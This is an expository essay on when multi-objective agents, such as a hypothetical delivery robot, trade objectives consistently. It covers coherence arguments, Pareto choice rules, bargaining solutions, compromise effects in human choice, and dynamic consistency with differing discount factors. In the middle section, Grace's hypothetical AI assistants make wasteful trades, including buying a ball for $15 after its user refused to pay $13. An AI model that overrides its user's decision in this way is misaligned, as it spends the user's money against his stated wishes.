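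Mamou answers that decision theory takes the description of a choice as given and assumes it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice has to choose between saying that the bare list of home, Rome and mountaineering is complete, in which case he is inconsistent, and saying that cowardice belongs on it, in which case he isn't. Decision theory can't determine which description is right, and Mamou thinks this needs a separate theory. Having to settle on one description stops Herb from changing descriptions whenever it suits him, though he can still insist on a strange one.

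### What the agent wants, and what it does

The same difficulty arises in a debate about artificial intelligence, where the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence alone doesn't let us predict how an agent will behave. If a creature just lies on the ground and twitches, we can still invent a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does, given the whole history of the world so far, and 0 to everything else. The creature maximises this function perfectly. Since every moment has a different history, no two situations are alike, so the creature can't be inconsistent.

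Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that a creature isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior. Its coherence also depends on what it actually wants. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't use the morning classes. If the assistant just likes agreeing to things, its choices may be coherent. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep his money, and weighs these aims differently in each deal, then it has paid $2 a week for the morning classes and given them up for $1, so by its own standards it has reason to change.

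This is a good answer to Shah when we know what the agent wants. Often we don't, and Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference. The problem is less serious for the delivery robot, because its owner bought it to make safe and fast deliveries. A utility function that rewards the robot for whatever it does is no use to him.

Grace also accepts that some odd preferences are coherent. An agent that values each "Tuesday-red ball" at fifteen blue balls, and every other red ball at ten, has no obvious internal reason to change. Whether it loses anything depends on what the preference means. If the agent wants balls that it acquired on a Tuesday, as a collector might, it will keep them and lose nothing. If it wants red balls in general but wants them more on Tuesdays, it may buy one for fifteen blue balls on Tuesday and sell it for ten on Wednesday, leaving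 it with the same number of red balls and five fewer blue ones.

### Putting a number on similarity

We can make the judgement about which differences matter more precise by measuring them. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, computer scientists who work on fairness in automated decisions, proposed a condition under which similar people receive similar treatment. The more alike two people are, the less a system may differ in how it treats them. We can adapt this to weights. Let w(x) be the safety weight that the robot uses in context x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between contexts x and y, which is small when they are alike. The condition is that for every pair of contexts,

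|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y),

where L is a positive constant. With more than two objectives, the left-hand side is the distance between two weight vectors, each scaled to sum to 1.

If two contexts are at distance zero, the robot must use the same weights in both, as the working definition requires. An observer who knows only the supporting weights can apply the condition by checking whether any weights in the supporting ranges satisfy it. For the robot that takes A and then C, the closest possible weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so it passes only if L × d is at least 0.4. If L is 1 and the two jobs differ only in the time of day, so that the owner puts them 0.1 apart, the robot fails. If the afternoon parcel contains urgent medicine and the owner puts the jobs 0.5 apart, it passes.

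The condition depends only on the product of L and the distance, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Setting the distance between two contexts therefore determines how far the weights may move between them. If all distances are zero, the agent must use one set of weights for everything, and if all distances are large, any behaviour satisfies the condition and the problem of individuation returns. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, but applying the condition requires them to state that decision explicitly.

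An agent can also satisfy the condition and still do worse than it could. Suppose there are five kinds of job in a row, each 0.1 from the next, with the first and last 0.4 apart. The robot's safety weight can fall from 0.7 to 0.3 along the row without breaking the rule, so the robot can take A at one end and C at the other. If points of safety and speed are worth the same on every job, it would still have done better to take B at both ends. The theorem on common weights applies even when the weights change gradually.

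Different choices in similar situations can be consistent if a point is worth more in one situation than in the other. Suppose the robot takes A when the parcel is fragile and C when it isn't. A point of safety may protect more when the parcel is fragile, and if so, the owner can multiply the safety scores on fragile jobs by some factor and keep the weights fixed. Choosing C on the ordinary job requires a safety weight of 0.3 or less. With such a weight, A beats B on the fragile job only if the factor is at least 49/9, or about 5.4. The owner can compare that figure with what he pays out for broken parcels. If fragility only doubles the value of safety, it justifies some change in behaviour, but not this much.

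### Who sets the distance

Mamou's point about descriptions suggests that the distance between two contexts should be fixed before anyone looks at the agent's choices. The agent shouldn't set the distance itself, at least not afterwards, because it could always declare that the contexts were far apart. Estimating the distance from the agent's past behaviour wouldn't help either, because erratic choices would make similar contexts appear very different and so excuse the agent's inconsistency.

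The owner of a delivery robot has an obvious claim to set the distance between situations, since he pays for the waste, but pedestrians bear much of the risk and may not agree that an impatient customer makes one street different from another. Almost everyone would put two shopping requests at distance zero if they differed only in which of two equally important wishes came first. Other cases depend on the subject. Filipović ends by suggesting that we stop dividing outcomes ever more finely and accept that requirements such as the ban on circular preferences hold only in some domains. Distances could also vary by domain, since the time of day may be irrelevant when delivering a parcel but very important when treating a patient who needs a drug every six hours.

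### Values that depend on context by nature

Some people dispute the assumption made so far, that an agent has one set of priorities unless something justifies a change. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, DragonGod (2023) argues that intelligent systems don't have fixed final goals, and that their values are "contextual influences on decision making". The post draws on *shard theory*, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how values form. In this theory, experience builds up many separate influences on an agent's decisions, called shards. Rewards strengthen or weaken them, and different situations activate different ones.

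DragonGod's main evidence comes from animals. Fear, play, friendship and love helped mammals to survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value these things for their own sake, not as a means to having more offspring. Selection for a single goal therefore produced creatures with many values. This is a reason to doubt that training an agent towards one goal will give it that goal. It is weaker evidence that the agent's values will conflict, because an agent can have many values and still weigh them consistently. DragonGod describes the whole argument as low-confidence speculation.

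The post doesn't reject consistency altogether. It quotes Turner, who calls utility "a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations". In Turner's example, the measuring stick helps someone who values dogs and diamonds to make plans that don't waste resources she could have used to get more of either, but it doesn't give her one utility function for every context. A commenter on the post adds that agents will tend to resolve the inconsistencies they notice among things they care about, without wanting to become maximisers of a single function.

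This is compatible with the working definition, which covers only similar situations. The disagreement is about how much of an agent's sensitivity to context is worth keeping, and one way to find out is to show the agent what it has lost overall. Suppose Turner's dog lover trades two diamonds for a dog at the kennel, where she can think only about dogs, then trades the dog for one diamond at the jeweller's, where she can think only about diamonds. She comes home with no dog and one diamond fewer. If she saw all the day's trades together, she would presumably wish she had acted differently.

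Maurice would probably stand by his three choices on reflection, because he minds being a coward. Herb can't defend choices that lose him money, because money is the only thing he says he wants. The robot's owner would keep a special rule for urgent medicine, but he would drop one for afternoons once he saw that it lowered safety and speed by 4 points each. The test allows an agent to stay sensitive to context wherever it still wants to after seeing what it loses by doing so.

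The answer may also depend on the context, though. If someone asks the dog lover at the kennel, she may well say the dog was worth two diamonds, so it is better to ask her at home. And some agents might see their losses and not care. Grace thinks inconsistent creatures often want to reform, but she doesn't claim that they always should by their own standards. She also points out that people remain stubbornly inconsistent in some well-known choices between gambles.

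An agent that works for someone else doesn't have the final say. In another of Grace's examples, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and his AI then buys him one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Paying more on Tuesdays may be fine by the AI's own goals, but together they have paid $2 more than they needed to, which gives the owner good reason to change the AI.

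## Rules for choosing on the Pareto frontier and the weights they imply

An agent can follow the same rule every time and still trade its objectives at different rates. One such rule is "take the fastest route that is safe enough". The rule sets no weights for speed and safety, but each choice it leads to is consistent with only some weights, and these can change with the routes available.

### Six rules

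Suppose each option scores x on one objective and y on another. These are six common ways to choose among the undominated options:

- The *weighted sum* maximises w₁x + w₂y.
- *Lexicographic order* maximises x and uses y only to break ties, much as a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match.
- A *floor* on one objective maximises y among the options with x ≥ ε. Textbooks call this the epsilon-constraint method.
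- The *Chebyshev rule* starts from the ideal point (x\*, y\*), which combines the most x and the most y on the menu and is usually out of reach. The rule minimises the larger of λ₁(x\* − x) and λ₂(y\* − y), where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants.
- The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises (x − d₁)(y − d₂) among the options that are at least as good as (d₁, d₂) on both objectives. This is the disagreement point, which is what two bargainers get if they fail to agree.
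- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* draws a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and takes the farthest available point along it. There, (x − d₁)/(x\* − d₁) = (y − d₂)/(y\* − d₂), so both bargainers get the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

The two bargaining solutions were meant for two people dividing a gain. When a single agent uses them, each objective takes the place of a person, and the disagreement point might be what the agent gets by doing nothing.

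Some of these rules can pick an option that has no supporting weights, such as (4, 4) on the menu of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The weighted sum never picks it, and lexicographic order picks one of the extremes. A floor of 3 on x picks (4, 4). So does the Chebyshev rule with equal constants, because (4, 4) falls 6 short of the ideal point on each objective, while each extreme falls 10 short on one. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules also pick (4, 4), because its Nash product is 16 while the others' are zero, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky line passes through it.

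A floor on x can select any undominated option. If the floor equals that option's own x, any option that meets the floor with more y would dominate it, so there is none. The Chebyshev rule can select any undominated option that isn't the best on either objective. If each objective's constant is 1 divided by the option's shortfall from the ideal point on that objective, both weighted shortfalls equal 1. Any option that did better by this rule would have to be better on both objectives, and no such option exists.

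This matters for machine learning, where many methods search for good policies by trying different weights. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) point out in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* that such methods can't find policies on the parts of the frontier that bend inwards. An agent that is willing to choose between policies at random doesn't need those policies, because some mixture of other policies does better on average. But in the paper's example, the operators of a hydroelectric plant would not want a policy that might drain the reservoir completely, however good it was on average.

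### Two jobs

Suppose the delivery robot has two jobs and can choose any setting between full safety and full speed on each. Let x be safety and y be speed, neither of which can be negative. On job 1, the undominated settings satisfy x + y = 10, so each added point of speed lowers safety by one point. On job 2, they satisfy x + 2y = 10, so each added point of speed lowers safety by two. A point of safety is worth the same on both jobs, and so is a point of speed.

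The table shows the robot's choice on each job under each rule, the resulting total, and the total if the robot instead applies the rule once, to its combined scores for the day. The weighted sum uses weights of 1 for safety and 1.5 for speed. Lexicographic order puts safety first, and the floor is 6 points of safety per job, or 12 for the day. The Chebyshev constants are equal, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

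| Rule | Job 1 | Job 2 | Total, job by job | Total, applied once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Lexicographic | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | (20, 0) |
| Floor | (6, 4) | (6, 2) | (12, 6) | (12, 8) |
| Chebyshev | (5, 5) | (6.7, 1.7) | (11.7, 6.7) | (12.5, 7.5) |
| Nash | (5, 5) | (5, 2.5) | (10, 7.5) | (10, 10) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5, 5) | (5, 2.5) | (10, 7.5) | (11.4, 8.6) |

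At the weights used in the weighted sum, a point of speed is worth 1.5 points of safety. Gaining a point of speed requires giving up one point of safety on job 1 and two on job 2, so the weighted sum is highest with full speed on job 1 and full safety on job 2. This combination looks the most erratic. The Nash solution has the same total safety and 2.5 points less total speed, although it looks far more balanced.

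The floor is the simplest example of where the waste comes from. Each point of safety takes away a full point of speed on job 1 but only half a point on job 2. A robot that needs 12 points of safety over the day should therefore get 10 of them on job 2 and the other 2 on job 1, which leaves it 8 points of speed. With a floor of 6 on each job, it has to get four more of those points on job 1 instead of job 2, which leaves it only 6 points of speed.

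Lexicographic order wastes nothing here, because any weights that count safety at least as heavily as speed support (10, 0) on both jobs. For any finite set of finite menus, a large enough weight on safety supports the lexicographic choices, since even the smallest difference in safety then outweighs the largest difference in speed. An owner may think (20, 0) is a terrible result for a delivery business, but he would be objecting to the robot's priorities, not its consistency.

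### Where the changing weights come from

On a straight frontier, the slope determines the supporting weights, which are the same at every point between the two ends. The weights are equal on job 1, but on job 2 speed counts twice as much as safety. So any rule that chooses a point strictly between the ends on both jobs is incoherent under the working definition. The floor, the Chebyshev rule and both bargaining solutions all choose such points.

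For the Nash solution, there is a formula for the weights. Near the chosen point, a small step along the frontier changes x by Δx and y by Δy and leaves the product almost unchanged, which means that

Δx/(x − d₁) + Δy/(y − d₂) = 0.

The supporting weights are therefore proportional to 1/(x − d₁) and 1/(y − d₂), so an objective that has gained little gets a heavy weight. On job 2 the robot gains only half as much speed as safety, so each point of speed counts twice as much as a point of safety. On job 1 the formula gives equal weights.

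The loss from inconsistent weights depends on the shape of the frontiers. Suppose they are curved, with x² + y² = 100 on job 1 and x² + 4y² = 100 on job 2. The Nash solution's implied weights are the same as before, 1 to 1 on job 1 and 1 to 2 on job 2, and its total is about 14.1 points of safety and 10.6 of speed. Using weights of 1 and 1.37 on both jobs gives the same safety and 10.9 points of speed. That is about 3% more speed, compared with a third more on the straight frontiers. Inconsistent weights do less damage on a curved frontier because a modest change in weights moves the choice only a little.

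The Nash solution is consistent in another sense. If the disagreement point is fixed, it ranks all options by their product, so removing an option it didn't choose never changes its choice. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks it. If a new speed limit capped speed at 6 on job 1, the Nash solution would still be (5, 5), but the ideal point would move from (10, 10) to (10, 6) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to (6.25, 3.75). The Nash solution is wasteful for a different reason. Maximizing the product on each job doesn't maximize the product of the day's totals, which is 75 under the Nash solution when 100 was possible.

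When the robot goes job by job, the two bargaining solutions make the same choices because both treat the objectives alike and ignore the units of measurement. Any other rule that does both and picks an undominated point would choose the same settings. If the robot's owner measured speed on job 2 in half-points, the frontier would be x + y = 10, just as on job 1, and a rule that treats the objectives alike would have to pick (5, 5). If the rule also ignores units, it has to pick the same setting when the owner goes back to whole points, where that setting is (5, 2.5). So no rule of this kind can avoid waste when the robot applies it job by job. To avoid waste, the robot has to know that a point of speed is the same size on both jobs, and a rule that ignores units can't use that information.

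### Before or after the coin lands

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied rules that pick an outcome for a group from a menu showing what each member would get. Suppose a coin decides which of two menus the group will face. The group can apply its rule after the coin lands, or it can apply the rule beforehand to plans that cover both cases. Myerson's *linearity* condition amounts to requiring the same expected result either way. He proved that any rule that satisfies this condition and never picks a dominated outcome must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the members' payoffs.

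A weaker condition, *concavity*, requires only that deciding beforehand leaves nobody worse off than waiting. Myerson showed that a rule that satisfies concavity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and never picks a dominated outcome, must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. In its simplest form, an egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain. If the robot used it to equalise safety and speed on each job, it would choose (5, 5) and (3.3, 3.3), for a total of 8.3 points of each. If it equalised them over the whole day, it would get 10 of each. The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity because planning ahead helps both objectives, but a robot that failed to plan ahead would still lose 1.7 points of each.

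With other rules, planning ahead can help one objective at the expense of the other. Suppose we replace job 2 with an easy job on which the robot can get 10 points of safety and 2 of speed with no trade-off. Applying the Nash solution to each job separately gives (5, 5) and (10, 2), for a total of (15, 7). Applying it once to both jobs together gives a total of (11, 11). Neither total dominates the other. If x and y were the gains of two business partners, the one who received x would want to settle each job separately, and the other would want to settle both together.

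Bloch and de Clippel (2008), in *Cores of Combined Games*, call a rule additive if it makes no difference whether negotiators settle issues separately or as a package. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley required additivity of his method for dividing gains among people who cooperate. Bloch and de Clippel note that the Nash solution is not additive.

Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, designed a bargaining solution under which both sides always prefer to agree at once rather than wait for some uncertainty to resolve. Rosenmüller (2003), in *The Maschler-Perles solution*, describes it as the only solution that has the usual independence of units and is also superadditive, meaning that nobody gets less from settling two problems together than from settling them separately.

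This still doesn't make it safe to choose job by job. The Perles-Maschler solution treats both objectives alike and doesn't depend on their units, so it too picks (5, 5) and (5, 2.5) on the robot's original jobs. It only guarantees that the robot could plan ahead without getting a worse result on either objective. It also doesn't extend to more than two objectives, since *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) proves that its axioms contradict one another for three bargainers.

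### Reasons to choose case by case

The robot's owner may still have good reasons, such as fairness, to apply a rule to each job. To get the better total of (12, 8), the robot has to do job 1 with only 2 points of safety, and the pedestrians on that street gain nothing from the 10 points of safety somewhere else. If the owner thinks each group of pedestrians has its own claim to safety, then safety on job 1 and safety on job 2 are separate objectives and should not have been added together.

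Hayes and colleagues make a similar distinction for a traveller who makes the same journey every day and cares about time, cost and comfort. The traveller might want to balance these on average over a long period, or on each journey. Hayes and colleagues note that the two aims require different methods, although each leads to a single policy.

Hard limits are another reason. A bridge that can carry ten tonnes can't carry fifteen today just because it carried only five yesterday. If 6 points of safety is a limit of this kind, the settings below it were never available to the robot and should be excluded. The rest of job 1's frontier runs from (6, 4) to (10, 0), and the rest of job 2's runs from (6, 2) to (10, 0). Choosing (6, 4) and (6, 2) is then coherent, because both are best under any weights that count speed at least twice as much as safety. Their total of (12, 6) also has the most speed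 the robot can get within the limit.

This behaviour is therefore wasteful if the floor is just a convenient way to balance safety against speed, but fine if it is a real limit. One way to find out is to ask the owner whether he would accept 5.9 points of safety on one job in return for a large gain on another. If he would, the floor isn't a hard limit, and he would do better to set it for the whole day.

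Some people choose a bargaining solution because they don't know how to compare the objectives. The owner might not know how many minutes of delivery time are worth a given reduction in the risk of an accident. Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies every Nash product by 60, so he would still choose the same option. With a weighted sum, he would have to adjust the weights to be sure of the same choice.

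But he then needs a disagreement point, and the choice can depend heavily on it. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gave an example of two people who pool their money to buy one lottery ticket. Compared with buying nothing, one ticket is worth 0.025 to the first person and 0.24 to the second, while another is worth 0.005 and 0.86. The products are 0.0060 and 0.0043, so the Nash solution picks the ticket that the first person prefers. His gain is five times as large with that ticket, while the second person's gain is only 3.6 times as large with the other. The first person gets his way because he barely cares whether they buy a ticket at all. He would lose this advantage if a new ticket offered a prize he badly wanted.

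That is an odd way for one agent to set its priorities, though it may describe bargaining realistically. If the robot's owner would be nearly as safe leaving the parcel at the depot, that is hardly a reason to give safety more weight once the robot is on the road.

### Compromise and attraction in human choice

People's choices also depend on the menu in ways that fixed weights can't explain. The *compromise effect* is a tendency to prefer an option when it lies between two extremes. The *attraction effect* is a tendency to prefer an option when the menu also includes an option clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its main rival.

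In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky tested the compromise effect with Minolta cameras from a shop catalogue. They asked 106 students to choose between a basic model at $169.99 and a better one at $239.99, and the students split evenly. Another 115 students could also choose a top model at $469.99. In this second group, 22% chose the basic camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the top one.

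If each student had fixed weights on price and quality, the top camera should have attracted mostly students who cared a lot about quality and would otherwise have bought the middle one. The middle camera's share should have fallen to about 30%, and the basic camera's should have stayed near 50%. Instead, the basic camera lost more than half its share. Among students who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the proportion choosing the better one rose from 50% to 72%.

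One explanation is that people treat the menu as information. *Choice in Context* reports a second version of the experiment that makes this less likely. All the students looked at the same five cameras before choosing, so both groups knew what was on the market, and the effect appeared again. *Extending Compromise Models* describes a subtler version of the explanation, in which shoppers aren't sure how much quality they want but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. Someone who thinks his tastes are average could then reasonably pick the middle of whatever range the shop offers. It also notes that researchers still disagree about whether the compromise effect is a sensible inference of this kind or a bias.

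A rule much like the ones above can produce both effects. De Clippel and Eliaz's *Reason-based choice* (2012) treats a person as two "inner selves" who each rank the menu by one criterion and have to agree on a choice. On each criterion, an option scores one point for every option it beats. The person chooses the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest. Economists call this rule *fallback bargaining*.

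When only the basic and middle cameras are available, each wins on one criterion and loses on the other, so the lower of each camera's two scores is 0 and they tie. When the top camera is added, the middle one beats one rival on price and one on quality, so its lower score is 1. The other two each come last on one criterion and have a lower score of 0, so the middle camera wins. The rule also produces the attraction effect if the top camera is replaced with one that is slightly more expensive and slightly worse than the middle camera, but still better than the basic one. The middle camera then beats both rivals on quality and one on price, so it wins again.

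Fallback bargaining uses only rankings, so it doesn't need numerical scores, but it ignores how much better one option is than another. For example, with two goals, it picks an option that scores (1, 1) over options that score (10, 0) and (0, 10).

Fallback bargaining doesn't match people's behaviour exactly. In another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, students divided almost evenly between a $39.99 Emerson cassette player and a $149.99 Sony. When other students could also choose a $64.99 Sony, 9% chose the Emerson, 48% the cheaper Sony and 43% the more expensive one. The rule correctly favours the middle option, but it treats the two extremes alike, so it can't explain why the Emerson lost a much larger share than the expensive Sony. Simonson and Tversky suggest that people see quality as the purpose of a purchase and price as a means, so they dislike getting the lowest quality available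 more than paying the highest price.

The evidence for the attraction effect is weaker. When *Choice in Context* offered students $6 or an elegant Cross pen, 36% chose the pen. When the options also included an ugly pen, 46% chose the Cross and 2% the ugly one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other researchers later failed to reproduce the effect in several experiments with realistic products, including two that Simonson and Tversky had run. Lee (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that Simonson thinks the effect still holds, with some caveats.

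Another experiment in *Choice in Context* comes closer to multi-objective incoherence, because the menu stayed the same and only the participants' earlier choices differed. Students chose between gifts of cash and coupons, each good for a book or a CD, and one student picked at random would receive a gift they had chosen. In their first three choices, one group had to give up $15 in cash for each extra coupon and the other $5. Both groups then made the same two choices at $10 a coupon, such as $47 and five coupons against $37 and six. On average, 73% of those who had seen coupons at $5 took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen them at $15.

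Each student saw only one of the two prices, so no student's choices were visibly inconsistent. But the gap suggests that for about a quarter of them, a coupon's value depended on which price they had seen first. Simonson and Tversky ran a similar test with computer memory, where they thought such a shift could be justified because buyers can learn from earlier prices what counts as a good deal. They found it harder to justify for the gifts, because someone who is barely willing to give up $10 for a book coupon has no obvious reason to change his mind after seeing other gifts in which a coupon costs $5 or $15.

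## Keeping trade-offs consistent over time

The theorem on common weights assumes that the agent picks a policy at the start and then follows it. But an agent that acts over weeks or years has many chances to reconsider. It is *dynamically consistent* if it still prefers to do what its earlier plan prescribed when the time comes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a person who is dynamically inconsistent. He prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days he takes the $100 instead of waiting one more day for the $110.

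Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom called *sequential consistency*. Suppose an agent may or may not reach a certain point, and it prefers one way of continuing from there to another. The axiom requires the agent to keep that preference once it reaches that point, regardless of what might have happened instead. Sequential consistency follows from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, but they think it is much harder to reject than independence.

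A dynamically consistent agent can still appear to change its weights from one day to the next, and sometimes it has to.

### Making up for the morning

Suppose road closures leave the delivery robot with a single route in the morning. Half the time it is the safe route A (10, 0), and half the time it is the fast route C (0, 10). In the afternoon, the robot can choose between A, C and the balanced route B (7, 7). The owner wants balanced days, so he scores each day by the smaller of its total safety and total speed.

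After a morning on A, the robot's total would be (20, 0) if it took A again, (17, 7) if it took B, and (10, 10) if it took C. These totals score 0, 7, and 10, so it should take C. After a morning on C, it should take A for the same reason. The robot chooses differently from the same three options, and no single set of weights supports both choices. But the two afternoons differ in how much safety and speed the robot already has, and the owner cares about that.

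The robot could instead take B every afternoon. Its days would then total (17, 7) or (7, 17), for an average of (12, 12), which is better on both objectives than (10, 10). Whether the owner should want this depends on when he applies his score. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards, the total reward from one run is called the *return*. When there are several objectives, the return R has one number for each, and there are two ways to apply a score u:

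- The *scalarised expected return*, u(E[R]), averages the returns over many runs and then scores the average.
- The *expected scalarised return*, E[u(R)], scores each run and then averages the scores.

| Afternoon policy | Totals for the day | Score of the average | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make up for the morning | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Always take B | (17, 7) or (7, 17) | 12 | 7 |

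The two criteria rank these policies in opposite orders. This can't happen with a weighted sum because, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes, a linear score gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging.

Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose choice between the criteria depends on her employer. She should score her average journey if he is flexible, but each journey separately if he fines her whenever she is late. A patient who will choose a treatment only once should also score each possible outcome separately.

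An agent that scores each run has to remember what it has already received. B scores 7 on its own and C scores 0, so a robot that forgot its morning on A would choose B and end the day with 7 instead of 10. Many learning methods have the same problem because they rely on the Bellman equation, which treats the value of a run as the reward now plus the value of what follows. That sum is wrong here because a morning on A and an afternoon on C each score 0 separately but 10 together.

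*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests adding the history of past rewards to the agent's description of its situation. As *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out, the agent then still needs rewards after training ends. The robot can't keep a running total unless something keeps measuring the safety of its trips, which is harder to measure than their speed.

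Another option is to score each step separately and add up the scores, which requires no memory. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends this when a combination of rewards matters at the moment it occurs, for example when the designer wants to penalise dangerous combinations. If the owner cares about the whole day, this method has the same drawbacks as choosing job by job.

### Plans that make sense only beforehand

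Suppose the owner scores the average, so the robot plans to take B every afternoon. One morning it gets route A, and it recalculates at noon. Because the morning is no longer uncertain, B now leads to a total of (17, 7) and a score of 7, while C leads to (10, 10) and a score of 10. The robot switches to C. After mornings on C it switches to A, and its average falls from (12, 12) to (10, 10).

This violates sequential consistency. B was the better choice after a morning on A only because the robot might have spent the morning on C instead. A robot that scores each day separately doesn't have this problem, as long as it remembers how it spent the morning, because one day's score doesn't depend on what happens on other days.

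Limits on averages cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent violates the axiom if it maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit. In the two jobs used earlier to compare choice rules, the robot gives up one point of safety for each point of speed on the first job and two on the second. Suppose a coin decides which job the robot gets, and the owner wants expected safety to be at least 6. The best plan is to choose (2, 8) on the first job and (10, 0) on the second. But if the robot applies the limit again after the coin lands, it will reject (2, 8) because its safety score is only 2. It then loses speed on average and gains no safety, just as it did with a separate floor for each job.

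The robot can avoid this by working out which weights support its plan and then keeping them. Equal weights support B, so the robot takes B every afternoon without thinking about the morning. Equal weights also support the plan for the coin toss, but all settings on the first job tie under them, so the robot has to remember the setting as well.

### When objectives have different discount rates

An agent may care about some objectives mainly in the present and about others almost as much in the future. A *discount factor* is the number by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The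 agent adds the two objectives with equal weights. On the first day, it values the coming days as follows:

| Day | Value of playing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day after that. It is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working and 1.00 for always playing. But if the agent starts each day with equal weights again, it will face the choice in the first row of the table every day. Each time, it will play and put off work until the next day, so it will end up always playing, which is the worst of the three plans.

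To carry out its plan, the agent has to change its weights. Each day, it multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9, so the ratio of the work weight to the play weight grows by a factor of 1.8 per day, or about 5.8 over three days. Since play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, the agent should work whenever this ratio is more than 5/3, which it already is on the second day.

These weights change only because the agent measures value from a new starting point each day. If it always measures value from the first day, a single pair of equal weights supports the whole plan, as the theorem on common weights implies.

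Pitis proved that this problem is general. He starts from four axioms:

1. *Expected utility.* The agent's combined preferences, and the preferences for each objective, satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so they rank uncertain prospects by expected utility.
2. *Dynamic consistency.* Today's preferences about what to do tomorrow are the same as tomorrow's.
3. *Pareto indifference.* If two prospects are equally good for every objective, the agent is indifferent between them.
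4. *Technical conditions.* The method of combining objectives works for any set of objectives, including those with different discount factors, and every objective can affect the result.

Pitis showed that no combined preference satisfies all four axioms if it depends only on the current situation and ignores how the agent got there. (He requires at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.)

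The proof compares two ways of valuing plans that differ only from tomorrow onwards. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent values a plan by adding up its objectives with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. It can discount each objective by its own factor, γ₁ or γ₂, and then add them, which gives tomorrow's values weights of w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. Or it can add tomorrow's values first and discount the sum by a single factor γ, which gives weights of w₁γ and w₂γ. The two methods have to agree for every pair of plans, so γ must equal both γ₁ and γ₂, which is impossible if the objectives have different discount factors, such as 0.5 and 0.9.

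An ordinary weighted sum works when the objectives share the same discount factor. If the factors differ, the weights have to depend on the past, but the agent doesn't have to remember all of it. In Pitis's solution, the agent keeps one extra number per objective and updates it at each step using that objective's discount factor. If the factors never change, the agent only needs to know how many steps have passed.

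*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that serves several people with different discount factors. In its example, the agent has to wait in one state before moving to another, and the best number of steps to wait depends on the discount factors. Every step of waiting looks the same, so an agent with no memory can't tell when to stop.

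### How long a plan should bind

Under dynamic consistency, the agent's preferences on the first day strongly influence its later choices. After ten days, the agent in Pitis's example weights work about 357 times as heavily as play, so it will in effect never play again, even though it would plan some play if it started afresh on any new day. Pitis considers this a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to set long-term policy, because later generations would have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

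But resetting the weights every day doesn't benefit later days, because always playing is worth only 1.00 whichever day the agent starts from. Pitis suggests resetting less often. If the agent returns to equal weights every ten days, it plays on one day in ten, and its plan is worth 3.04 at each reset. That is a little less than the 3.20 it could get by binding itself forever, but better than always working.

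He also proposes a gradual version called *historical discounting*, in which the agent blends its old weights with fresh ones at each step. In one example, the agent's preference slowly shifts from constant play to playing once every ten days. If it uses only fresh weights, it plays for the first five days, and its behaviour is worth 2.635 by the standards of the first day. If it keeps 98% of its old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.198 by the same standards, close to the maximum of 3.200.

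Sometimes the priorities themselves change. Hayes and colleagues describe governments that buy military equipment. A submarine can take more than ten years to build, and a new government may have different priorities from the one that ordered it. The new government can be dynamically consistent without sharing its predecessor's priorities. But cancelling orders is expensive. If two parties alternate in office, and one orders submarines and the other cancels them, both may get less than they would from a compromise that each kept.

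### When the people an agent serves disagree about the facts

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied a machine that acts for two people with different goals and beliefs. He asked which policies are undominated when each person calculates expected utility from their own beliefs.

The two people start with weights w₁ and w₂. After a series of observations o, the machine should choose the action that maximises

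w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o],

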